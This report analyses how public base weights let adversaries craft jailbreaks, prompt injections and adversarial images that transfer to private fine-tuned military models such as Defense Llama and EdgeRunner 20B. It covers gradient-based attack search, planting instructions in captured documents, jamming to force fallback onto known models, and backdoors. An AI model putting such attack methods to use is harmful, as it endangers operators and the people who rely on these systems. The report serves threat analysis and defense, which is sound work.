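# How public base weights expose fine-tuned government and defense AI systems

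## What an outsider can do with published model weights

Some government agencies and defense contractors build their AI systems from language models that companies such as Meta, OpenAI or Nvidia publish for anyone to download. They train a model further on their own data, perhaps intelligence reports or maintenance records, and run the result on a closed network. The data and the finished model stay private, but a foreign intelligence service can download the original model and study it for as long as it likes.

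How much this helps an attacker depends on what the public files contain and on what the agency has added to them.

### Weights, fine-tuning and two kinds of attack

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The model's weights are the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, and a modern model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* defines a model as "open-weight" if its weights are freely available for download. The training data and code may stay secret. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's Llama 4 in that group but counts Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as fully transparent, even though Nvidia held back some of the data.

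Developers train language models in stages. They first train a model on a very large amount of raw text, after which it can only continue the text it receives. They then train it on example answers and human ratings, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The base model is whichever version the agency downloaded, so it may come from either stage. If it is a raw text predictor, it has few trained refusals for an attacker to get around.

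Fine-tuning continues training from the published weights on a smaller, more specialized dataset. Each training example shifts the weights slightly to make the desired answer more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added matrices. Where the base model uses a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, and only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ are new. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, a typical setting, $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. A LoRA derivative (a further-trained model whose own weights are kept private) therefore consists of the unchanged public weights plus a small private addition.

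Two kinds of attack recur in the research. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its training would otherwise lead it to refuse. The person who types it is usually the person who wants the answer. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, which the model then follows instead of its user's instructions. Here the user is typically the victim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces the weakness to a design fact: language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, much as the databases behind decades of SQL injection attacks did. (NIST calls the hidden-instruction kind "indirect", since it also counts some instructions typed by the user as injections.)

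An outsider needs someone inside a closed network to type in a jailbreak, but can deliver a prompt injection through a document that enters the network.

### Levels of access

Researchers classify attacks by the attacker's access to the target model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute everything that happens inside it. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and read the outputs, as any chatbot customer can. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds a no-box setting, in which the attacker gets no response from the target while preparing the attack.

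An agency's fine-tuned model fits none of these descriptions well, because two models are involved and the attacker's access to them differs.

| Setting | Weights of the target | Answers from the target | Weights of the model it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Black-box | No | Yes | No |
| No-box | No | No | No |
| Public base, private derivative | No | Usually not | Yes |

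Tan and colleagues define this last case by three conditions: the attacker has white-box access to the base model, has no access to the derivative, and knows that the derivative came from the base. The attacker does not know the fine-tuning data or the training settings. NIST's term "gray-box" covers everything between white-box and black-box, but its examples, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, do not describe someone who holds an earlier version of the parameters.

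The idea of attacking a model through its public base predates chatbots. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) attacked image classifiers built from public "teacher" models. *Headless Horseman* (2020) examined attackers who know all of an image model except its last layer. Later papers differ mainly in how much access the attacker has to the target. In *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), the attacker can query the derivative, while *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) allows access only to the public model, a setting it calls "grey-box".

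*PubDef* (2023) makes the assumptions that come closest to describing a guarded system. Its attacker can submit finished inputs to the target but cannot find a working one by trial and error, because in settings such as malware detection a failed attempt immediately exposes the attacker. It also assumes the attacker cannot train a neural network, which would be unrealistic for a state.

The attacker must also know which base the agency used. Vendors and agencies often announce it. When they don't, the attacker can prepare for several models from a fairly short list of popular ones. There are also ways to infer a model's base from its behavior. Wang and colleagues matched image models to the bases they were built from, and *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) tested a hard version of the task, in which some candidate bases were slightly altered copies of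 others. With six candidates, the method identified the right base for 19 of 27 classifiers built on altered models and 15 of 27 built on unaltered ones. Both studies concern image models, and both methods require querying the fine-tuned model, so a closed network would block them.

### What the base weights give

The most obvious benefit of downloading a model's weights is that an attacker can practice on the model without being observed. NIST's list of defenses for a hosted model includes logging what users do, banning those who misbehave and capping the number of queries, all of which depend on the attacker going through the operator's servers. NIST reports that even efficient black-box attacks on classifiers can need up to about 1,000 queries, each of which can leave a record. A downloaded copy has no operator to keep that record or enforce those limits. Zingg and colleagues point out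 that the developer can neither monitor a published model nor take it back, and that finding a weakness currently depends mainly on how much computing power someone will use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that malicious actors may be able to use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones that the closed provider's monitoring would have made harder to find directly.

An attacker who has the weights can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. The attacker can then identify promising changes before trying any of them, rather than testing one wording after another, as someone with only query access must. The best-known method of this kind for language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for text that makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request. Having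 the weights also lets an attacker compare the model's internal activations when an attack works and when it fails.

Zingg and colleagues conclude from earlier research that white-box methods can outperform the best black-box ones, but they note that black-box attacks already succeed often. The base weights may therefore not add much if an attacker can query the system freely. They should matter most when the system is on a closed network, because the attacker then has only the public model to practice on.

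Finally, an attacker can fine-tune the base model several times on different datasets and check which attack inputs still work. Tan and colleagues did this as part of their attack. For each base model, they made five derivatives using public datasets for instruction-following, mathematics and coding, then treated one as the hidden target and practiced on the other four. They found that prompts built on a model's own base transferred to it better than prompts built on unrelated models.

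The targets were laboratory models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, all built from chat versions. The same researchers trained both the practice models and the targets. An outsider imitating an agency's classified training data would know less about it, so the practice models might resemble the agency's model less closely.

Tan and colleagues observe that an input crafted using a shared base model may also threaten derivatives that nobody has deployed yet. An adversary could therefore prepare as soon as a popular model is released, long before any agency has finished adapting it.

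The agency can run all the tests an outsider can, and can also run them on its fine-tuned model, but it may not do so.

### What stays hidden

Most obviously, the attacker lacks the fine-tuned weights. They can compute gradients only on the base model or a practice model. These approximate the fine-tuned model's gradients, but the attacker cannot measure how good the approximation is.

A deployed system also has a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's input. It describes the model's job and may restrict what the model should discuss. The attacker has never seen this text. People who can query a model can sometimes extract its system prompt. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. An outsider can't use this method without query access to the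 deployed system.

Many systems also run filters around the model, often separate models that stop the exchange when they classify an input or output as harmful. These filters may block an input that works on the base model alone. This protection is weaker if the agency's filter also came from a public source, because an attacker can download it and practice against both the filter and the base model. Zingg and colleagues report some evidence that access to a model's guardrails raises the success rate of attacks, and NIST warns that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

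An outsider also cannot see which tools the model is connected to or what permissions they have. An agent, meaning software that lets a model take actions such as searching a database or running code, can do only what its operator has set up. A successful attack on the model might produce a misleading summary in one system and a stolen file in another, and the attacker cannot tell from the weights which to expect.

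The outsider must also get the input to the deployed system. NIST distinguishes query access, the ability to send a model inputs, from resource control, the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will later read. Downloading the base model provides neither. The outsider needs an insider with an account, or a document that someone carries across the boundary and the system then processes. Even then, the outsider may never learn whether the input worked, and so could not use the result to improve a second attempt.

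A laboratory test that runs an attack input directly on a fine-tuned model measures whether the attack survives fine-tuning, which an agency might assume its private training data prevents. Against a fielded system, the same input would also have to reach the model, pass the filters, work alongside an unknown system prompt and gain access to a tool worth misusing. The laboratory success rate therefore cannot be used as the success rate of the full attack.

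### Misuse and tampering

This exposure is a disclosure risk, because the adversary knows most of what the private model started from. People often confuse it with two other risks of open weights.

The more familiar threat is misuse, in which someone downloads a model, strips out its safeguards and runs the copy for their own ends. This is easy to do. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that anyone with the weights can remove safety behavior entirely, by fine-tuning on a few harmful examples or by editing the weights directly. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for a model with its refusals removed. Misuse harms third parties but leaves an agency's own system untouched,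 however many uncensored copies of its base model are in circulation.

Zingg and colleagues argue that openness currently favors attackers on jailbreaks, partly because language models are hard to patch and partly because an attacker can keep using the old, vulnerable copy after a patch appears. An agency's derivative is just as hard to patch, but an attacker cannot keep the old version in use there, because the agency decides which model runs on its network and can withdraw one that proves weak. The agency would then need to choose the replacement carefully, since a model from the same base might share the weakness.

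Before an agency downloads a model, an attacker can alter its weights and pass the altered copy off as the original. A dishonest developer can also publish a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model persisted after users fine-tuned it. Agencies can compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with the one the developer published. This detects an altered copy from a look-alike website, but not a backdoor that the developer put in the original. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the edits it tested can remain visible when an inspector compares the suspect weights with a trusted reference copy, but it does not prove that such a comparison would reveal every edit.

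None of those checks protects against disclosure. Even if the agency downloaded a genuine model from an honest developer and the hash matches exactly, an adversary can download the same model. Unlike tampering, this doesn't require getting a corrupted file into the agency's supply chain.

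## Government and defense systems built on public models

Vendors have named the public model behind several US military AI systems, so an adversary often wouldn't have to guess which one was used. Scale AI and EdgeRunner AI have described fine-tuning public models to make Defense Llama and EdgeRunner 20B. Other systems may run public models as Meta, Google, Nvidia or OpenAI released them, in which case an outsider can download the same weights. Most public information about these systems comes from the companies that sell them or supply the models.

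### Defense Llama

Scale AI announced in *Defense Llama* (2024) that it had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies on armed conflict. It called the dataset "vast" but gave no size, and it did not specify which Llama 3 model it used. The model runs inside Donovan, Scale AI's platform for government customers, and is available only in controlled US government environments.

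DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* describes a demonstration that a reporter watched at Scale AI's Washington office. Dan Tadross, who runs the company's federal work, said the model was trained first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which taught it to write in the style US intelligence agencies prefer.

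Tadross said that one purpose was to reduce refusals. Ordinary models kept refusing to answer questions about war planning, even on classified networks where users were authorized to ask them. In the demonstration, Defense Llama gave a long answer about choosing a munition to destroy a hardened structure while sparing a nearby civilian building, while an unnamed commercial model returned an apology and a refusal.

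Jailbreaks are less important for Defense Llama because Scale AI deliberately removed some of its refusals. An attacker gains little by making the model discuss munitions when its users can already ask about them. An instruction hidden in a report could still do harm by distorting the answer a planner receives.

The reporter saw the model working, but only in a demonstration by the vendor. The evidence that anyone uses it is Tadross's statement that some people in combatant commands (the headquarters that direct US military operations) had access on "certain networks". He would not name the networks or the units.

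Defense Llama's status in 2026 is unclear. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks, and neither Scale AI nor Meta was among them. The military could still be using Defense Llama under an older contract, and it can also get Llama models through other suppliers. Meta says its partners Amazon Web Services and Snowflake are expanding the military's access to Llama on highly sensitive networks.

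### EdgeRunner 20B

EdgeRunner AI, a startup that makes models for laptops and other local devices, has published a much fuller account of its work. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) describes how the company trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records that language models wrote from military documentation and websites. One model summarized each document, another used the summary and a passage of the text to write questions and answers, and a third approved, corrected or discarded the results.

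The team made more than 40 training runs and found that training worked best with a learning rate at or below one millionth. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Three of the runs differed only in this setting. On the largest military test, the run at one millionth made 13% more errors than the finished model, the run at five millionths made 56% more, and the run at ten millionths made 128% more.

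Despite the low learning rate, the finished weights may not be close to OpenAI's, because the final run went through the data ten times. The team did not report the distance. The model still kept most of the base's general ability. The team compared it with gpt-oss-20b on six public benchmarks, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and it was significantly worse in only one of the 18 comparisons. A derivative that keeps this much of its base's ability may also keep its weaknesses, though these benchmarks did not measure those weaknesses.

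The company claims that EdgeRunner 20B matches GPT-5, a much larger closed model from OpenAI, on military tasks. The team ran four military tests at the same three settings, which gave 12 comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, and the other seven showed no significant difference.

| Test | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
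|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | No clear difference | No clear difference | EdgeRunner better |
| Combat medic | 446 | No clear difference | No clear difference | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

All seven ties come from the three smaller tests, which could easily miss a real gap. On the cyber test at medium reasoning, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, and this still counted as a tie. These results therefore don't support the claim that it is "no worse than GPT-5", at least for medics and cyber staff.

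Outsiders also can't check the scores. EdgeRunner AI wrote the tests and keeps them hidden, citing national security, although US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. Another language model, a derivative of Llama 3.3, graded the answers.

The company designed the model to run on laptops without a network connection. Its software can search a document the user selects and add the relevant passages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. FitzGerald and colleagues report test results but do not describe any military unit using the model.

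EdgeRunner AI has published training details that would be useful to an adversary: the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data, prompt format and training software. Much US military doctrine is also public. An outsider could use all this to train practice models that resemble EdgeRunner 20B, though the resemblance would be imperfect without the original records. Tan and colleagues assumed a less informed attacker, who knows neither the fine-tuning data nor the training settings.

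### Llama at Special Operations Command and Lockheed Martin

SOFchat is a generative AI platform for US Special Operations Command, which oversees the special forces of all the services. Its maker, Legion Intelligence, announced in July 2025 that the whole command could use it. The company listed mission planning, intelligence analysis, training management and live event monitoring among its uses, but did not name the model behind it.

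The link to Llama comes from two other announcements. Legion Intelligence said in *Legion Secures Contract Extension with USSOCOM* (May 2025) that it was deploying Llama for the command's "on-premises and austere environments", meaning local servers and remote sites. Meta says that SOFchat brought Llama to American special operations forces. Neither company mentions fine-tuning. Legion also works in the cloud, where it may use other models, so probably only part of SOFchat runs on Llama.

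Legion claims that SOFchat produces intelligence reports 18 times faster and summarizes video nine times faster, but it did not explain how it measured this. Meta repeats both figures, but this adds little because Meta has an interest in promoting Llama. *Legion Intelligence Introduces Edge AI Offerings* (ExecutiveBiz, May 2026) still described the 2025 deployment as command-wide. The same article advertised an event and disclosed that Legion was sponsoring it.

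By then Legion had a newer product that relied on different public models: Centurion III, a laptop-sized system for small teams that can't count on a connection (Legion Intelligence, 2026). According to Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026), it uses closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro while online and switches to a model stored on the device when the connection drops. The local models include Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

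The device switches models without any action by the operator, so an adversary who can jam the connection could move it from a closed model to one the adversary has already downloaded and studied.

Legion says that Centurion took part in two military exercises, one with Special Operations Command and one with the intelligence staff of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. An exercise is better evidence of use than a product launch, but it doesn't show routine use. The accounts of the exercises don't include which local model ran.

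Lockheed Martin uses Llama for work further from the battlefield. Meta says the company's Skunk Works division built a "virtual subject-matter expert" for the Joint Simulation Environment, a government flight simulator. Engineers used the assistant to learn how the simulator works and write code compatible with it. Meta does not say whether Lockheed Martin fine-tuned the model. An attack on this assistant would most plausibly put bad code into training software, and engineers might catch it in review.

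If Legion or Lockheed Martin used the models as released, their systems have no private weights to protect them. An attack developed on the public model would not need to survive fine-tuning, because the deployed model would be the same. The only remaining defenses would be the system prompt, the filters and the difficulty of reaching the network.

### The Pentagon's 2026 agreements

In May 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover two kinds of classified environment, which the department labels Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. The department did not specify which models each company would supply.

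Two of the eight, Nvidia and Reflection, matter most here because they offer open-weight models. TechSpot reported that Nvidia's agreement centers on Nemotron. Reflection, a startup founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, had not released any model when it made its agreement. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Beam was released on October 5. The department had therefore agreed to use Reflection's technology five months before anyone could download it. Reflection has also joined a government-backed effort to develop models for South Korea, but TechSpot described that effort as serving the country's market, not its military.

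Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) covered the agreements on the day of the announcement, so it confirms that the department made them but not that anyone was using the models. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, complained that the department had told Congress and the public too little about its use of these tools.

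The models officials have since named as in use are closed. In September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models after a contract dispute. He discussed ChatGPT and Grok, which users of the Maven intelligence and targeting system had tried as replacements, but did not mention Nemotron (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

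The same is true of unclassified work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). The Pentagon says more than 1.7 million people have used it. Outsiders can't download the weights of the flagship models behind these products, so public base weights don't directly expose any of this work.

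Public models seem to be used mainly in equipment that has to work without a connection, and in networks where an agency wants to own the model outright. In June 2026, NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* announced that Palantir, whose software runs Maven, would build custom Nemotron models for US agencies. The agencies would train them on their own data, run them on isolated networks and keep the resulting weights. This arrangement, in which private models are derived from a public base, could spread across much of the government. However, NVIDIA described the project as a plan, and most of its examples were civilian, such as food safety and highway maintenance.

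### ChatBIT

Chinese military research systems built on public models are exposed too. In 2024, reports surfaced of one such system, ChatBIT, which was built on Llama. That November, DefenseScoop cautiously described it as an AI tool made by researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army, with possible military applications. The reports are evidence of research, but they do not show that Chinese forces ever used the system.

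If a system like ChatBIT entered service, US intelligence agencies could download the same version of Llama and use it to prepare against the system in the ways the previous section described. The Chinese researchers could not stop anyone else from studying the model because Meta had already published it, which is also why Meta could not stop them from using it.

### How an outsider learns the base

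The easiest way to identify the public model behind a government system is to read the vendor's announcement. Scale AI put "Llama" in its product's name, and EdgeRunner AI named its base model in the first sentence of its paper. Model developers also announce their government customers, as Meta and Nvidia did. Meta's Llama 3 license requires anyone who distributes a derivative to display the notice "Built with Meta Llama 3". Contract records usually identify the vendor and the agency, so an outsider can work out whose announcements to read even if the record doesn't mention a model.

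This information can go out of date. Meta describes an earlier EdgeRunner AI model as Llama-based, but EdgeRunner AI built EdgeRunner 20B on gpt-oss. Legion promoted Llama in 2025, and a year later the local models reported for Centurion III came from Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. An adversary who prepared only for Llama would have missed both changes. There are still few candidates, however. Llama, gpt-oss, Nemotron and Gemma cover every US system described here, and Beam may soon join them.

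Someone who can query a system can also test which base model it was built on. The method in the 2021 fingerprinting study of image classifiers starts with a candidate base and constructs pairs of images that look different but that the candidate processes almost identically. If the target also gives matching answers for both images in each pair, it probably came from that candidate. Overall, the method was right 63% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

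That is good enough to narrow the search for a base model but not to identify it conclusively, and the origin of a language model that writes long answers might be easier or harder to detect. An insider or someone with a captured laptop could run such a test, but a foreign service outside a closed network would have to rely on what vendors publish.

### Which inputs an adversary could influence

An adversary who knows the base model still has to get text or images into the fine-tuned model's input. The last column of this table lists possible routes, inferred from the vendors' descriptions. Nobody has publicly shown an attack through any of these routes on the systems listed.

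| System | Public model | Fine-tuned? | Material an adversary might influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Llama | Llama 3 | Yes | Intelligence reports, captured documents |
| EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b | Yes | Documents a user loads, foreign text for translation |
| SOFchat | Llama at some sites | Not stated | Public posts and news, live reporting, video |
| Centurion III | Gemma 4, Nemotron 3 or gpt-oss-20b | Not stated | Captured documents, imagery and map data |
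| Lockheed Martin's assistant | Llama | Not stated | Outside code and technical documents |
| Palantir's planned models | Nemotron | Planned | Forms and records that the public submits |

SOFchat probably takes in the most outside material. Legion says SOFchat connects to Dataminr, a service that scans public sources such as social media for early signs of events. Anyone could post a hidden instruction there, but Dataminr selects and condenses what it finds, so the instruction might not reach SOFchat intact. Another model may also process the video before Llama receives any text about it.

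Captured documents give an adversary a more direct route into these systems. ExecutiveBiz lists "document exploitation", or extracting intelligence from seized papers and files, among the uses of Centurion III. An adversary writes those files and can leave some where soldiers will find them. The soldiers then carry them past the network boundary, and a disconnected laptop may process them with a model that the adversary also has.

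Lockheed Martin's assistant and EdgeRunner 20B are harder to attack this way if their users load only official manuals. The risk rises when the same tool handles foreign material, for example if a soldier uses EdgeRunner AI's translation feature on a letter found in a house.

Nvidia says that under Palantir's plan, agencies will keep improving their models with new data and feedback from daily use. If that data includes outside documents, an adversary's text could end up in a single answer and, more slowly, in the next round of training. How much this matters depends on how carefully each agency screens the data, which neither company has described publicly.

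## Why attacks built on a base model can work on its derivatives

An adversary who gets a document or image into a closed network still has to fool a model whose weights they have never seen. They have a reasonable chance because fine-tuning starts from the public weights and may not change them much. An attack that fools the base model by a wide margin can be less effective against the fine-tuned model and still work.

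### The margin argument

An attack input works when its margin, $s$, is above zero. For an image classifier, the margin is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right label. For a jailbreak, it is the probability that the model starts to comply minus the probability that it starts to refuse.

The margin depends on the input $x$ and on the model's weights $\theta$. Fine-tuning adds an update $\Delta$ to the weights. If the update is small, the new margin is approximately

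$$s(x;\theta+\Delta) \approx s(x;\theta) + \nabla_\theta s(x;\theta)\cdot\Delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta s$ lists how strongly the margin responds to a change in each weight. (An attacker uses a different gradient to build an input.) Multiplying each entry by the change in that weight and adding the results gives the total effect of fine-tuning on the margin. The attack still works if its margin on the base model is larger than the reduction caused by fine-tuning.

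Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has only three weights and that fine-tuning changes them by −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. Two attacks happen to have the same gradient, (1, −2, 0.5). Fine-tuning then changes both margins by the same amount:

$$(1)(-0.2) + (-2)(0.1) + (0.5)(0.2) = -0.3$$

The first attack had a margin of 0.8 on the base model, so it has 0.5 left and still works. The second had a margin of 0.2, so it ends up at −0.1 and fails. Tests on the base model that recorded only success or failure would have shown no difference between them.

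The direction of the update matters as well as its size. If fine-tuning had moved the three weights by the same amounts in the opposite direction, both margins would have grown by 0.3, strengthening both attacks. An update of the same length directly against the gradient would weaken the attacks most, reducing each margin by about 0.69, but the first attack would still succeed.

In a model with billions of weights, changing the weights in most directions has almost no effect on any particular attack. An update to 8 billion weights in a random direction would typically change the attack's margin by about one ninety-thousandth as much as an update of the same size in the worst direction. Fine-tuning isn't random, and training a model on new examples of refusals, for instance, could directly reduce a jailbreak's margin. But an agency that trains a model on maintenance records isn't trying to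 block an attack.

An attacker who doesn't know the update can't calculate the loss, but can try to build an attack with a margin. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks on image classifiers needed this margin. In the public model, some of their altered images were only just outside their correct category, and when fine-tuning shifted the boundaries between categories, the fine-tuned model classified them correctly again. The team then designed its attack to push images much further from their original category.

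*Downstream Transfer Attack* comes closer to a direct test. It measured how far attack images shifted a public model's internal features from their normal values, then tried the same images on a fine-tuned copy. For all three public models checked, the larger the shift, the more often the attack worked on the copy. Something similar may be true of language models, since Tan and colleagues could tell from a base model's internal activations which jailbreaks were likely to transfer.

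The approximation gets worse as the update grows, because the gradient changes along the way. It explains why attacks can transfer, but it can't predict how often an attack will work on a particular derivative.

### How little LoRA trains

LoRA seems to suit the attacker well, since it trains so few numbers. Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, has 8.03 billion parameters (another word for weights), most of them in 32 similar layers. One common setup applies LoRA to two matrices in each layer, the query and value matrices, which help control how the model uses earlier parts of the text. The query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the value matrix is 4,096 by 1,024. At rank 16, LoRA trains

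$$32 \times \left[16(4096+4096) + 16(4096+1024)\right] = 6{,}815{,}744$$

numbers. That is about 0.085% of the model's size, and an attacker can download all the rest.

A LoRA derivative doesn't necessarily behave 99.9% like its base. LoRA limits which directions the update can take, but not its magnitude or how directly it opposes an attack. The update $BA$ can also change every entry of the matrix it modifies, and each layer passes its altered output to the next.

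A very small addition to a model can reverse a behavior. For example, if an internal signal of strength 1 makes the model refuse, a rank-1 LoRA addition could detect that signal and add −3 times its value, changing it to −2. The model would then comply whenever the signal appeared and otherwise behave as before.

Conversely, full fine-tuning at a very low learning rate can change all 8 billion weights so slightly that the model hardly behaves differently. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will still work. A better guide would be how much the model's responses to the attack have changed, which the agency can measure but an outsider can't.

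### Evidence from image models

Researchers have tested this kind of transfer on image models for much longer than on chatbots. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) provide the cleanest evidence that shared weights cause the transfer. They trained one small network on a large set of handwritten digits and used it to build attack images against a second network, which read digits from a smaller, separate collection. They trained the second network in different ways to see whether its starting point affected how well the attacks worked.

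The second network classified more than 80% of the attack images correctly when it started from random weights, but only 17.53% when it started from the first network's weights. When neither network was derived from the other but both started from the same older model, accuracy was 70.59%. Two derivatives of one base may therefore share some weaknesses, though in this test a direct parent was far more useful to the attacker.

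On the same task, attack images built on the parent did more damage than images built on the fine-tuned network itself. This happened because the attack took only one step along the gradient, and fine-tuning had made the network better at resisting such attacks when they were built on its own gradients. A stronger method with full access to the fine-tuned network would probably have done more damage.

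Later studies attacked models that people actually build on. CLIP is a public OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, and many vision systems use its encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) built attacks using only public CLIP encoders, without access to the systems they were attacking. They changed each pixel by at most 3% of its range, which is hard to see, and chose the changes that most distorted CLIP's internal description of every part of the image. They gave the altered images to more than 20 systems that use CLIP.

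The table shows four results for attacks built on a single CLIP encoder. Higher scores are better, and the rows use different scales.

| Task | System | Normal images | Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling every pixel | SAN (smaller version) | 54.1 | 6.1 |
| Finding familiar types of object | Detic | 51.1 | 20.1 |
| Writing captions | LLaVA | 106.9 | 57.0 |
| Answering questions about an image | LLaVA | 54.1 | 37.6 |

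LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, lost the least on question answering. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models often guess the answer from the question's wording, so they rely less on the image. LLaVA also uses a different version of CLIP from the one attacked.

Under the most effective attack, the object detectors kept an average of 29% of their normal score on types of object they had seen in training and 14% on types they had not. To recognize new types, a detector has to rely on what it inherited from CLIP. An agency's private training could therefore protect a model least where the model still depends on its base.

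Some of these systems are easier to attack than a fine-tuned model would be. FC-CLIP, for example, keeps its CLIP encoder frozen, so no update reduces the attack's margin. One version's pixel-labeling score fell from 57.0 to 0.9 when the attacker used an encoder of the same design, and to 24.8 when the attacker used a different type of CLIP encoder.

*Downstream Transfer Attack* gives clearer evidence about fine-tuning because the researchers fine-tuned every target. They adapted each of three public vision transformers, a type of image model, to ten datasets. Their attack had an average success rate of 93.11% against fully fine-tuned models and 95.22% against those fine-tuned with LoRA. It also lowered a fine-tuned object detector's score from 51.5 to 35.6 and a pixel-labeling model's score from 48.1 to 15.5.

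These rates look higher than they should, for a few reasons. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a success, including mistakes the model would have made on the unaltered image. Their attacker also had the exact test images, which an outsider usually wouldn't have if the images were classified. And across four datasets, the attack succeeded less often against the largest model they tested (75%) than against the smallest (93%).

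Zhou and colleagues tested an attacker with less information, who did not know which images or categories the target would handle. They built a single pattern to add to any image, and its average success rate ranged from 61% to 88%, depending on how the developer had trained the public encoder. A visible patch covering 3% of the image did better, averaging between 78% and 95%. In a separate test, they fine-tuned one entire encoder and reported that the attack still worked well.

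More recent work suggests that keeping the fine-tuning details secret helps less than an agency might hope. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes tests on 352 classifiers from 21 families of public models. The public weights were about as useful to the attacker as all the other information about how the target was made, such as its training data and fine-tuning method. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) report in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* that attacks built on CLIP and similar models also disrupt image search and depth estimation. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) likewise attack a model's features without choosing a task in advance in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*.

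Nearly all of these attacks only had to cause some kind of error. A jailbreak or prompt injection usually has to produce a particular kind of answer, which is harder. So although the image results show that weaknesses can pass from a base model to its derivatives, their success rates are weak evidence of how often attacks on language models would carry over.

### Satellite and drone imagery

Militaries use vision models to look for ships, vehicles and aircraft in more images than analysts could check by hand. Developers of satellite-image models often start from a public model because this cuts training costs and improves results. *REOBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark for such models, lists several modeled on CLIP, including RemoteCLIP and SkyCLIP. Any that also started from CLIP's weights may share its weaknesses.

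An attacker may not need satellite images to prepare an attack on a model that analyzes them. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* describes an attack that starts from a public model for general vision tasks, picks out a few fragile neurons (individual units inside the model), and changes an image to disturb them. The researchers report that it worked on various satellite-image models and datasets, although it uses no information specific to remote sensing.

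Getting the altered pixels into the image is harder. A country whose airfield appears in a satellite photograph can change only what is on the ground, not the image file, and the camera, the weather and image compression will all affect the result. A patch is more realistic than an invisible change to every pixel, because someone could paint one on a roof. But Zhou and colleagues added their patches digitally, and covering 3% of a satellite image could mean painting a very large area.

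*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) tries to make such attacks look more natural with patterns that resemble fog. The attack succeeded up to 83.74% of the time on models whose internals the attacker could not see, and it withstood JPEG compression and filtering. However, the fog was computer-generated, and nobody can arrange real fog in a chosen pattern. The study also tested transfer between models of different designs rather than from a base model to its derivative.

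An adversary has much more control over a picture on a seized phone or in a social media post. They can choose every pixel, although the system may later resize or compress the image. If soldiers load captured files into a model that reads both text and images, the pictures could carry an attack, as the documents could. The LLaVA results, which are the most relevant here, show a model giving worse captions and answers, not following an attacker's orders.

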